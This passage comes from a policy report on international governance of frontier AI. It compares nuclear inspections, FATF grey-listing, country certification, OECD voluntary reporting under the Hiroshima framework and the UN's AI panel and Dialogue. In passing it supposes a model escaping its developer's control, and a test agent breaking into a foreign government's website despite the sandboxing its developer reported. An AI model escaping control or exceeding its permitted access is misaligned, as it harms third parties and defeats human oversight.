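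The IAEA has inspectors, which the Council of Europe convention lacks. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material and open their sites to the agency. Inspectors compare a state's accounts with what they find on site. They fix seals to containers, install cameras and take swabs that can reveal traces of undeclared work. States that accept an additional protocol must give inspectors access to more places, sometimes at short notice.

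The International Atomic Energy Agency has a measurable quantity to look for. It treats eight kilograms of plutonium as the amount at which it cannot rule out that a state could make a bomb, and it plans inspections around how quickly a state could turn missing material into a weapon.

If a state does not comply with its nuclear safeguards agreement, the 35-member board of the International Atomic Energy Agency can report it to the UN Security Council. The board reported Iran in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. Reporting North Korea in 1993 achieved less. The country announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

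An AI agency could inspect chips, data centres, records of training runs and finished models. Chips are the closest equivalent to plutonium because inspectors can count them. Suppose a treaty capped the training of one model at 10²⁷ operations, and a data centre held 100,000 chips that could each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Together the chips could perform 10²⁰ operations a second, so reaching the cap would take at least 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days. An inspector who knew the number and type of chips could rule out a breach in the site's first three months without seeing any code.

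After that, the inspector would need records of how the chips had been used, because developers can use the same hardware to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. A developer could also split a training run across ten sites or use undeclared chips. The agency would therefore have to account for most of the world's advanced chips, including smuggled ones.

AI is harder to inspect than nuclear energy in some ways. Models, unlike plutonium, can be copied, and a copy works as well as the original. An agency that capped training compute would also have to lower the cap as training methods improved. To check a limit on capability, inspectors would have to test the models themselves, and companies would worry about losing trade secrets.

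An AI agency would also have to start by inspecting the United States and China, because they have most of the computing power. Both are among the five states that the non-proliferation treaty recognises as nuclear powers. These states do not have to accept the full inspections that other members do, and they offer the International Atomic Energy Agency only selected civilian sites. The nuclear precedent therefore shows that powerful states will agree to have others inspected, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they would open their own most valuable sites.

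If the agency's inspectors found that an American or Chinese developer had crossed a limit, the developer's government could veto Security Council sanctions. The finding would still be of some use, because other countries could impose their own sanctions and the rival power would know that the limit had failed. But the agency's main contribution would be inspection, and punishment would have to come from elsewhere.

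### How a club can punish without a treaty

G7 leaders set up the Financial Action Task Force at their Paris summit in 1989 to fight money laundering. It has no founding treaty, and its 40 recommendations are not legally binding. Its members now include China, and more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards through regional partner bodies.

Enforcement begins with a mutual evaluation. Experts from other countries study a country's laws, then visit for two or three weeks to see whether the laws work in practice, for example whether prosecutors bring cases and courts confiscate criminal money. The members discuss and adopt the experts' report. A country with serious weaknesses usually has a year to make progress.

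If a country does not do enough, the Financial Action Task Force agrees an action plan with its government and publishes the country's name on a grey list. A few countries, including North Korea and Iran, are on a separate black list, and the task force calls on governments to take countermeasures against them.

Grey-listing is expensive for a country because banks elsewhere respond by asking for more documents, delaying payments or dropping customers whose business no longer seems worth the trouble. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a 2021 International Monetary Fund working paper by Kida and Paetzold, estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of national output. Listed countries often have other problems that put investors off, and it is hard to separate the effect of those problems completely from the effect of listing.

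Governments work to get off the list. UA.News' *Monaco has signed the Council of Europe Protocol* (2026) reports that Monaco was trying to leave the list in October, when it also signed a protocol on confiscating criminal assets. A voluntary standard can therefore carry a real penalty without a Security Council vote, because thousands of banks impose that penalty for their own reasons.

The G7 could start something similar for AI. Experts from several countries would examine whether a government requires its developers to report incidents, whether its testing institute gets access to new models, and whether anyone has ever enforced the rules. They would publish the results and name governments that failed to improve. This would go well beyond having companies report on themselves to the OECD.

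The penalty is harder to reproduce for AI. A bank can easily refuse a payment from Monaco, but few companies would give up the best American models because the United States had been listed. Size already protects countries from listing in finance. A 2016 evaluation found serious gaps in the American authorities' ability to find out who really owned a company, yet the United States was not put on the grey list. The method works best on small, open economies, while frontier AI is concentrated in the world's two largest economies. Listing could still be useful against a smaller country that tried to attract developers with lax rules.

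### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a penalty that would not depend on banks. An International AI Organization would certify countries whose oversight of AI met an agreed minimum standard, and each country would regulate its own companies.

Certified countries would ban imports of any goods whose supply chains involved AI from an uncertified country. They could also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified countries. The certifying organisation could make both bans a condition of certification, so a country that kept trading with an uncertified one would risk its own certificate. This would give each member a reason to punish outsiders, in addition to the members-only benefits that keep countries in the club.

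In aviation, for example, American officials assess whether other countries' regulators meet international safety standards, and airlines from a country that fails cannot start new services to the United States. The officials therefore do not have to inspect every foreign aircraft. An AI organisation would similarly have a few dozen regulators to assess, and could leave each one to deal with the laboratories in its own country.

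The import ban would be hard to enforce. Customs officers can see where a plane comes from, but they cannot tell which AI model a company used to design a pump or write its software. The more companies use AI, the more goods the ban would cover. A factory could also use a downloaded model without leaving a trace in the product.

A ban on chip exports is easier to carry out, as American controls show. But it gives the target a reason to develop substitutes, as the June access order did in Europe. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026), "AI sovereignty" was on the agenda when EU leaders planned their November meeting in Dublin.

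Enforcement is again harder against large countries. Canada could threaten to keep out goods from a small uncertified country, but a threat to stop buying American goods would not be believable. A coalition that included either the United States or China could put pressure on the other, but a coalition with neither could do little to either. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, so a government could move a forbidden project into its defence ministry.

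### Can anyone enforce a hard limit?

Sceptics argue that no forum can enforce a limit that nobody can verify, in which case the choice of forum would hardly matter. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 supports their argument. It bans biological weapons but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining. A limit on what a model can do has the same weakness, because a government cannot tell from outside what a rival's laboratory has built.

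One way to make an international rule enforceable is to limit it to activities where other countries could detect a breach. In 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could not agree on inspections for underground nuclear tests, so they signed a treaty banning only tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Each side could detect those tests with its own instruments, so the treaty needed no inspectorate. Abbott and colleagues rate it as binding and quite precise, with almost no delegation of authority.

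For AI, this favours a cap on computing power over a ban on capabilities, because large data centres use a great deal of electricity and are hard to hide, even if their purpose is not obvious from outside. But a rule that covers only what is easy to detect can leave dangerous activity unregulated. Underground testing went on for decades after the 1963 treaty, and an AI developer might reach a dangerous capability while staying below the cap. Good verification also did not make every country join. France and China stayed out of the treaty, and both tested bombs in the atmosphere in the years that followed.

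When the gains from a breach are ordinary, verification need not be perfect, because a moderate chance of detection can deter a government if the penalty is heavy. The arithmetic at the start of this section supports this. But if a government thought that crossing the limit would bring a lasting military lead worth 100, and that the harm from the worst sanctions would be 50, even certain detection would not deter it. Sanctions also would not undo the harm if the model had already escaped its developer's control. Enforcement of a hard limit therefore has to work mainly before the breach, through early detection and the ability to withhold chips or shut down a data centre.

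Supporters of a limit can also point out that most developers are companies subject to domestic law. A government can demand documents, protect employees who report a breach, and impose fines like those in the EU AI Act. International inspectors would then only need to check that each government was using these powers. This approach works well where governments want the limit to hold, but fails when a government wants its developers to exceed it.

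In that case, the most credible punishment is probably for one side to stop observing the limit if the other crosses it. This needs no court or vote, and it could work between Washington and Beijing if each preferred mutual restraint to a race. But each would have to discover a breach before the other gained a decisive lead. In the data centre example, monthly checks of the centre's records would limit an undetected head start there to about a month.

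Negotiators would also have to draft the withdrawal clause carefully. Arms control treaties usually let a state withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, often after three months' notice. Training up to the cap in the example takes 116 days, so a government could give three months' notice, start training the same day, and leave the treaty more than three weeks before the model exceeded the cap. The notice period would have to be longer than the fastest possible run and increase if the cap rose, or the treaty would have to reduce the amount of hardware a state could use while it was leaving.

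## What voluntary reporting through the OECD achieves

The OECD exerts influence by persuading officials to use the same terms, publishing comparable information and making it embarrassing to lag behind. It cannot inspect an AI laboratory or penalise a government that lets its developers exceed a limit.

### Influence without legal force

Most OECD texts begin in a committee of national officials, which may ask a group of outside experts for advice. The OECD's permanent staff write the drafts. Once the committee is satisfied, it sends the text to the OECD Council, where each member state has an ambassador. The Council can adopt it as a Recommendation if no member objects. Governments have no legal duty to follow a Recommendation, but they expect one another to make a serious effort to do so.

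Committees can also approve guidance themselves. The OECD (2026) published its *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* after its committees on digital policy and investment approved it on 26 January. The guidance builds on OECD guidelines for multinational companies. Each participating country has an office where a trade union or charity, for example, can complain about a company under those guidelines. The office can offer mediation but usually cannot punish the company. In *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, OECD Watch, which represents civil society organisations, criticises the new guidance for failing to identify many of AI's human and environmental risks but welcomes its risk-based approach.

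Peer review can put more pressure on a government. Officials from two countries examine a third, and the other members then discuss their report. In the 2000s, the OECD's working group on bribery repeatedly criticised Britain's outdated bribery laws, and Parliament replaced them in 2010. But Britain had signed a binding treaty against bribery, so its peers could judge it against clear duties. On AI, they have only a non-binding Recommendation. According to the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability*, an index now assesses countries' progress in carrying it out.

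### The AI Principles and a shared definition

That Recommendation contains the OECD's AI Principles. In 2018 a committee brought together more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions and universities, who met four times in about five months. The Council adopted the resulting text in May 2019. The text has five principles for those who build or operate AI, covering well-being, human rights and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. It also has five recommendations for governments.

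A few weeks later, the G20, which includes China, India and other countries outside the OECD, endorsed much of this language. In May 2024 the OECD revised the principles, partly to deal with generative AI. Under the new text, there should be ways to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing "undue harm". The text does not define undue harm, and this provision applies only "as appropriate", so a developer can decide for itself when to act.

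The OECD's definition of an AI system has probably had more effect than its principles. In the current version, an AI system is a machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. In 2023, OECD members dropped the 2019 version's reference to "human-defined objectives", which allowed the definition to cover systems whose goals emerge during training. They also added "content" to cover generative AI.

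The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention both define AI in nearly the same words as the OECD, so a company does not have to argue with each regulator about whether its product counts as AI. Governments had good reasons to copy the OECD's definition, because it saved them drafting work and imposes no obligations by itself. But the definition is so broad that it covers both frontier models and spam filters that learn from examples, so the EU had to add a threshold based on computing power to identify the most capable models.

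### How a company reports

The first version of the Reporting Framework, the OECD's questionnaire on the Hiroshima code, was open to organisations based in an OECD country, a member country of the Global Partnership on AI, or a country that had adhered to the AI Principles. The Global Partnership merged with the OECD's own AI programme in 2024. Its members include India, which is not in the OECD, so the Indian company Infosys was able to report. The OECD says the partnership's ministers have made wider participation in the framework one of their priorities.

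China is in none of these categories. It endorsed the G20's version of the principles but has not adhered to the OECD's text, so a developer based in China could not have reported.

The first questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections, covering subjects from risk assessment and security to labelling AI-generated content. Organisations could answer at any length. OECD staff then checked that each one came from an eligible country, had answered every question and had provided working links. They did not check whether the answers were true, although they could request supporting information that would stay private.

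The OECD publishes each report in full under the company's name. Companies that complete a report also appear under a Hiroshima Process brand, which the OECD says is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance.

A company faces no formal consequence for a vague answer, because it still counts as an answer. The company can lose its place under the brand if it gives a false answer, acts against what it reported, or goes more than a year without submitting a new report. But someone would first have to discover that an answer was false, and nobody is responsible for checking.

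### What version 2.0 changed

The OECD (2026) launched its *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* on 28 May, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. The questionnaire has 31 numbered questions, many with boxes to tick and room for a longer explanation. Labels show which questions are for companies that train models, which are for those that build applications on them, and which are for "deployers", the organisations that put AI systems to use. New questions cover agents, including whether people can interrupt them.

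The changes were largely meant to attract small firms. A company with eight employees that buys its AI from a supplier cannot say much about training data. On cybersecurity, it can now tick a box to say that the supplier is responsible under contract. Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial* called the first year's total of 25 companies modest and noted that large groups, unlike most small firms, already have compliance teams.

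Tick boxes should make the reports easier to compare. For instance, a reader could count how many developers cut off internet access when they test models. But companies answering that question may tick boxes "at the level of detail they consider appropriate" or describe their approach in general terms, so an empty box does not mean that a safeguard is missing.

The questions are mostly about procedures. Companies describe how they receive, share and record incident reports, but they do not have to list any incidents. OpenAI's second report appeared on 2 October, about three weeks after the company told Australia about the Medicare breach, and the questionnaire did not require it to mention the breach. Companies also say whether outsiders, including national AI safety institutes, test their systems by trying to break them, but they need not use any particular test or give the results. Each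 company explains how it decides that a severe risk has become unreasonable, and one without formal thresholds can describe its general policies.

Version 2.0 therefore collects background information relevant to all three example rules but imposes none of them. This information may still help negotiators. For example, if most developers already use similar thresholds, governments have a starting point for a common one.

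### Who reports and who does not

The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025, and the total reached 25 by the end of that year. On 2 October 2026 it published 31 reports under version 2.0. Four more had followed by 30 November, according to the OECD's public list.

| Developer | 2025 report | 2026 report, by 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft (US) | Yes | Yes |
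| Google (US) | Yes | Apparently yes |
| Amazon (US) | Yes | No, despite a pledge |
| Cohere (Canada) | No | Yes |
| Mistral AI (France) | No | No, despite a pledge |
| Meta and xAI (US) | No | No |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and other Chinese developers | No | No |

The three American laboratories usually regarded as leaders have submitted reports, which is an achievement for a voluntary scheme. But Meta and xAI could report and have chosen not to, and no Chinese company has reported.

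The total has risen, but some organisations have not reported again. Counting Google, 16 of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 did so again in 2026. By the end of November, the other nine, including Amazon and the Japanese company SoftBank, had gone more than a year without a new report. In May the OECD named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to use the new version, but only about 20 of them had reports on the list six months later. Anthropic reported although it was not among those named.

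Most of the growth came from organisations far from the frontier. The newcomers include RATP, which runs much of Paris's public transport, and Malt, a marketplace for freelance workers. Nine of the 31 reports published in October were from France, which had produced none in 2025. France held the G7 presidency and hosted the launch of version 2.0, so encouragement from the host government probably helped. If so, participation may drop when a less interested government takes over the presidency.

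Reports from deployers are useful because a hospital or railway can misuse a safe model. But they contain little information about the risks that a frontier rule would address, and participation figures that combine deployers with frontier developers can make coverage of the frontier look better than it is.

### What the first reports revealed

The OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks?* analysed reports from 20 organisations in 2025. It summarised what they wrote on each of the seven subjects and described the patterns.

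The OECD's summary, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, lists ten findings. Larger technology firms had more advanced ways of assessing risks to society as a whole. Developers of highly capable models had set thresholds at which they would add safeguards, and many organisations used AI tools to help test their systems. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few had gone beyond trials of watermarks and similar technical markers. Companies that sell to other businesses often disclosed information in contracts instead of publishing it.

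These findings cover what organisations wrote. A company that describes a careful testing programme may have one, may be planning one, or may have one that its managers ignore under commercial pressure.

*The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) draws on 24 reports, a survey of 110 people and interviews. It found that most organisations did not clearly separate what they were already doing from what they planned or were piloting. Many described attempts to break their own systems but rarely gave error rates or test scores. Thirteen reports covered the whole company, ten combined this with details of particular models, and one focused mainly on models, so even honest reports were hard to compare.

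The reports also varied in length, with Microsoft's running to 60 pages and Anthropic's to 10. A short report may be clearer than a long one, but some companies replaced answers with links to web pages that they could later change. Bogen and colleagues noticed that the developers under the most public scrutiny, which had the resources to give detailed answers, sometimes gave less detail than others.

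Google, Microsoft and Amazon all donate to the Brookings Institution, which published the review, and one of the review's ten authors had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time it appeared. The review is favourable to the framework overall, which makes its criticisms more credible. They are also easy to confirm by reading a few of the reports.

*Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework* (Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi, 2025), a set of slides by researchers at three Japanese universities, draws on interviews with 11 participating organisations. It describes firms writing for several audiences at once, including international bodies, regulators and business customers. The companies objected strongly when the researchers suggested ranking the reports, and argued that a ranking could punish honesty. They have a point, because a firm that admits weaknesses would score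 below one that hides them. But this is a reason to verify reports before ranking them, and companies with weak practices also have an interest in avoiding comparison.

### Does reporting change what companies do?

The best evidence that voluntary reporting achieves something comes from the participants. Several told the OECD that preparing a report had clarified who was responsible for what and improved communication between engineers, lawyers and executives. This is plausible, especially for a firm that had never written down its procedures. It is less likely to matter much at a frontier laboratory that already had a safety team and published policies.

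Any improvement could also have other causes. *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* (Hersey, 2025) notes that companies emphasised EU legislation in their reports as an influence on how they govern AI. If a company adopts a safeguard because of the AI Act and then describes it to the OECD, the safeguard should be credited to the Act.

The chemical industry's experience with a voluntary safety programme is discouraging. American chemical companies set up Responsible Care after a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984. Andrew King and Michael Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical firms and found that members were improving more slowly. At the time, the programme had no outside inspections and no real penalty for members that did little. The OECD framework has the same weaknesses, though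 it does publish each company's answers.

Published reports give outsiders a record to compare with a company's conduct. Suppose a company reports that it tests agents without internet access, and one of its test agents then breaks into a foreign government's website. Journalists and regulators could cite the report against the company, and many countries have laws against misleading customers or investors. This risk also gives company lawyers a reason to keep answers vague.

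The OECD plans to analyse the reports it received by 1 September 2026. Comparing the 16 returning organisations' old and new answers would be a start, but the change from open questions to tick boxes will make it hard to tell new safeguards from old ones that companies had not mentioned before. A stronger test would compare changes at companies that report with changes at similar companies that don't, using evidence from outside the reports.

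Governments could make the framework more demanding without a treaty. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments take good reports into account when awarding contracts, and that companies state which parts of their reports an independent auditor has checked. A ministry could go further and refuse to buy from any developer that lacks an audited report. Developers would then risk losing sales if they didn't provide one, and the ministry would not need other G7 members to agree.

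### What joining the Friends Group means

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group in May 2024 to win support for the process outside the G7. The group began with 49 countries and regions and had grown to 69 countries and the EU by August 2026, according to 春夏冬. A separate community of partners, mostly companies and international organisations, had 52 members by October.

Joining the Friends Group commits a government to very little. The government does not have to pass a law, make its companies report, or warn other members of an incident. Members support "the spirit" of the Hiroshima Process and carry out the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) action plan "on a voluntary basis". The plan consists mainly of workshops, seminars and shared advice. For example, Singapore offered to lead a session on the risks of agents, and Japan's communications ministry and the World Bank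 are running AI courses. Fayston Preparatory School, a Korean school that also files reports under the reporting framework, is helping to lead a study of how different governance frameworks fit together.

The group spreads the G7's vocabulary, and officials who learn it may use it when drafting national laws. But judging by attendance, interest seems uneven. Only 34 of the 66 members took part in its March 2026 meeting in Tokyo, nine of them at ministerial level, according to Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting* (2026).

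Some governments have joined the process even though their own companies cannot fully take part. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues counted 13 Friends Group countries whose organisations were excluded by the reporting rules, including Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and the United Arab Emirates. Three of the 13 are EU states that may qualify through the EU. Opening the framework to every Friends Group country would take the OECD little effort.

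### A bridge between the G7 and other countries

Supporters of the OECD see it as a link between the G7 and the rest of the world. Its staff can keep a G7 project going, and its texts, such as the AI Principles and its definition of an AI system, have often been used well beyond its membership.

One objection to reporting through the OECD is that its members are mostly rich, though they include Mexico, Colombia and Türkiye, and Indonesia and Thailand have applied to join. None of the organisations that had reported by November 2026 was based in Africa, Latin America or South-East Asia, and countries there usually receive OECD texts after the members have settled the wording. This matters less for reporting than it would for a binding rule, because anyone can read the published reports and the developers of most concern are elsewhere. China's absence is the larger gap for monitoring the frontier.

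The other objection is that reporting records what companies do without changing it, and this seems mostly right for the leading developers so far. Other countries have mainly adopted the OECD's wording, which takes almost no effort.

Shared language would be most valuable for incident notification, where governments need to agree on what counts as serious. The OECD has already published a definition of an AI incident and, in 2025, a common 29-item format for describing one. Its public incident monitor relies on news stories, so it could not have detected the Medicare breach while only OpenAI knew about it. Governments could write the OECD's definition and format into a duty to notify, and agree on that duty in a forum that includes the countries at risk.

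## Who is entitled to help make the rules

Some governments outside the G7 and the OECD object to rules they had no part in writing, even when they have no complaint about the wording. Their objection is about legitimacy, meaning whether those affected by a rule have reason to accept it.

Legitimacy affects whether countries follow the rules, because no forum can force a large country to obey. A minister who had no part in writing a rule will find it harder to defend at home and easier to drop when it becomes expensive.

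### Fair participation and good results

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two reasons for accepting a rule. A rule has input legitimacy when the people who must live with it helped make it, or chose representatives who did. It has output legitimacy when it solves a shared problem that people could not solve separately. Central banks rely mostly on output legitimacy. Voters tend to accept the arrangement while prices stay stable, even though few could name the officials who set interest rates.

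International bodies can do well on effectiveness and badly on participation, or the reverse. The Financial Action Task Force can impose heavy costs on a small country that had no part in writing its standards on money laundering, though its defenders point to its results. More than 80 countries signed the New Delhi AI declaration of February 2026, but it commits them to very little.

Good results do not fully make up for excluding the people affected. If the G7 countries wrote excellent tests for frontier models, they would still be deciding how much risk people in Kenya should face. But giving Kenya a vote in another forum would not reduce that risk if the developers' governments ignored the forum.

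### The argument for the UN

People who want the UN to write the rules usually argue roughly as follows:

1. Frontier AI affects everyone.
2. Those affected by a decision should have a say in it.
3. Only the UN gives every state a say.
4. So governments should make the rules for frontier AI at the UN.

Frontier AI affects nearly everyone, at least if exposure to a risk counts. About 2.2 billion people are offline, according to IT-Online. Bad advice from a chatbot will seldom reach them, but a disease engineered with a model's help could. The claim that nearly everyone is affected is therefore more convincing for a hard limit than for a rule on, say, how a model should answer medical questions.

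Few people reject the idea that those affected by a decision should have a say in it, but the idea is hard to apply. Robert Goodin pointed out in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that nobody knows whom a decision will affect until someone has made it. Taken literally, the principle would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. One reply is to give people a say in proportion to what they stand to lose, but the potential losses here are hard to compare. A hard limit on frontier AI might cost an American company billions of dollars, while without one a family in Lagos would bear a small share of a very large risk.

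"A say" is also vague. The G7 gave Kenya a limited say when France invited it into the discussions around the Évian summit. The UN's supporters need the term to mean something stronger, which is having a vote.

The UN has a good case on voting rights. *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules* (Mills, 2026) cites a UN advisory body's 2024 finding that 118 of the 193 member states, mostly in the Global South, had no part in any of seven major AI governance initiatives. The gap has probably narrowed since. The Hiroshima Process Friends Group alone now has 69 countries, but it lets them support a code that the G7 wrote, whereas any of them can propose a text and vote on it in the General Assembly.

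An equal vote at the UN does not give poorer countries the resources to take part in negotiations. Zambia abstained when a UN committee voted on an AI resolution in November 2026. *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (Rowan, 2026) reports that Zambia abstained because poorer countries had no secured resources to take a meaningful part in the next round of UN talks.

The argument also substitutes states for people. India, with more than 1.4 billion people, and Nauru, with about 12,000, each have one vote. States with about 8% of the world's population could in principle form a two-thirds majority. Many governments do not answer to voters. North Korea co-sponsored that November resolution, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), and it would be odd to treat its vote as representing North Koreans. A government that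 uses AI to watch its own citizens may vote against their interests.

Still, the smaller forums do no better on this point, since the G7 gives people in Indonesia or Nigeria no voice even through their governments. One remedy is to involve citizens directly. Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, argues that people across the world want to take part in the debate and that the UN should make use of this. Climate policy has a precedent in the 2021 "Global Assembly", for which organisers chose 100 people by lottery from around the world. It gave ordinary people a hearing but no power over the negotiators.

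The argument also needs a fourth premise, that rules made at the UN would work, so someone can accept the first three and still reject the conclusion. States can also have a say without all joining in the drafting. A small group could write a rule, and the General Assembly could then debate, amend and approve it. States outside that group would have less influence than if they had helped draft the rule, but far more than they have over a G7 text.

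### What the UN has built

In the Global Digital Compact of September 2024, UN members committed to a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it. The UN General Assembly created both the following August when it passed *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) by consensus.

Neither body may deal with military AI. The resolution ties the Dialogue to development goals and to closing the digital divide between countries. "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI is one of seven subjects it lists, alongside human rights, open-source models and help for countries that lack computing power.

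The UN's science panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact* reports more than 2,600 candidates. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed them, and Secretary-General António Guterres then put forward 40 people, including two Americans and two Chinese.

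In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to a Russian member. American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour. The American delegate, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and complained that the selection had not been transparent.

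The complaint about selection has some merit. The resolution required an open call with published criteria, but the Assembly voted on a single list that Guterres had drawn up. There is less sign of overreach in the panel's powers. It may only bring together and analyse existing research, in a yearly report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". It has no right to demand data from a company or inspect a laboratory. According to Tanner and colleagues, its co-chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies in their first report on the grounds that this would politicise the evidence.

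Governments had argued over how independent the panel should be. Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* gives an account by Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. The bloc wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the panel and more influence over nominations. Rich countries opposed any channel for government influence. In Scharpf's terms, the developing countries wanted more input, while the rich countries feared that this would weaken the output, because a report shaped by governments would be less credible as science.

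Both sides wanted to protect the panel from large technology companies, but Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at such companies in the United States. That is a weakness in a body that assesses those companies' products, although excluding everyone who works on frontier models would have ruled out some of the best-informed candidates.

### What the Geneva Dialogue settled

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance met for the first time in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists delegations from 163 countries, more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 organisations. About 30 UN members therefore did not send a delegation. The United States took part at working level, sending a White House adviser who spoke about AI adoption and economic growth.

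The main product was an 18-page summary by the two co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, which they released in September, according to de Mooij (2026), in *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance*. No government had to sign it. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas in which the co-chairs saw views converging:

- AI could do much for development, if countries weigh its benefits against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
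- Gaps in computing power, data, skills and institutions decide which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

A government could agree with every item without changing anything it does. None of them deals with notifying other countries of incidents, testing models before release or stopping at a limit. Guterres had asked for something more specific. According to a session chair quoted in a United Nations transcript, he had called for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods of verifying them.

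Governments also left open questions that would have to be settled before any rule could be made. According to the co-chairs, views still differed on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance". Governments even differed on human rights. *Dialogue as Governance* (Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns, 2026) found no mention of them in the statements of Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay all grounded their statements in human rights law. The three lawyers thought access to AI technology was the only recurring theme on which the UN could deliver commitments.

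In *The Internet Had a North Star*, Komaitis (2026) complains that the Dialogue meeting avoided conflict by giving less attention to contentious matters, such as job losses, mass surveillance and the growing power of a few companies. He warns that those disputes will move to national governments, company boards and smaller groups of states, where fewer people have a say. His criticism of the agenda is fair, but it would be less fair to blame the Dialogue for producing no rules, because governments set it up only for discussion and gave it two days a year.

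The second Global Dialogue on AI, which meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a harder task than the first. The panel will present a new report, and the co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* explains that these understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September. At that review, the Assembly may decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. The panel's members have terms until February 2029, but the Dialogue has only one more meeting scheduled.

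### Capacity first or safety first

Before the Geneva meeting, the organisers held six months of consultations and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building, meaning help with skills, institutions and computing power. Most other groups put safety first.

Governments may still care about safety despite the ranking, since it may have come a close second. Most of them have no frontier developer to restrain, but nearly all could use more computing power and trained staff. Organisations also chose whether to write in, and those already worried about AI were probably more likely to do so.

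Even so, the split matters for anyone who wants the UN to address frontier risk. An agenda devoted to safety alone would draw its strongest support from groups that cannot vote, and would offer most governments little of what they want.

In *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration*, Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) reject the choice between capacity and safety. They regard capacity as the foundation of safe AI, because rules need trained regulators, judges, auditors and incident responders to carry them out. This is plainly right for incident notification, since a warning is of little use to a government with nobody able to act on it. Countries also need some expertise to judge whether to trust another country's tests. The argument is weaker for a hard limit on frontier AI, because the few countries that would currently have to apply one already have most of the expertise.

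Developing countries might accept duties to test AI models and report incidents in return for training and computing power. The Montreal Protocol involved a similar bargain. In 1990 its richer parties agreed to pay into a fund that helped developing countries replace chemicals that damage the ozone layer. China and India had held out for such help, and both joined within about two years. A bargain on AI would also need funding, and the United States, the richest country, does not want to take part in a UN scheme.

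One form of help, releasing open-weight models, could also work against safety. It is among the cheapest ways to spread access to AI, and many developing countries want more of these models. But if they became capable enough to be dangerous, a hard limit might forbid their release.

### Why Washington refuses

The United States has not always opposed a role for the UN. Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) describes a US-led resolution on safe AI that more than 120 other states backed. Agreement has since become harder to reach.

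| Assembly text on AI | Result |
|---|---|
| American-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, March 2024 | Adopted without a vote |
| Resolution creating the panel and the Dialogue, August 2025 | Adopted by consensus |
| Appointment of the panel's members, February 2026 | 117 for, 2 against, 2 abstentions |
| Russian draft on AI governance, in committee, November 2026 | 79 for, 57 against, 47 abstentions |

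The four texts show that the UN can reach consensus on AI when the text is mild and the United States is willing. They dealt with different matters, so they are not a reliable measure of a trend.

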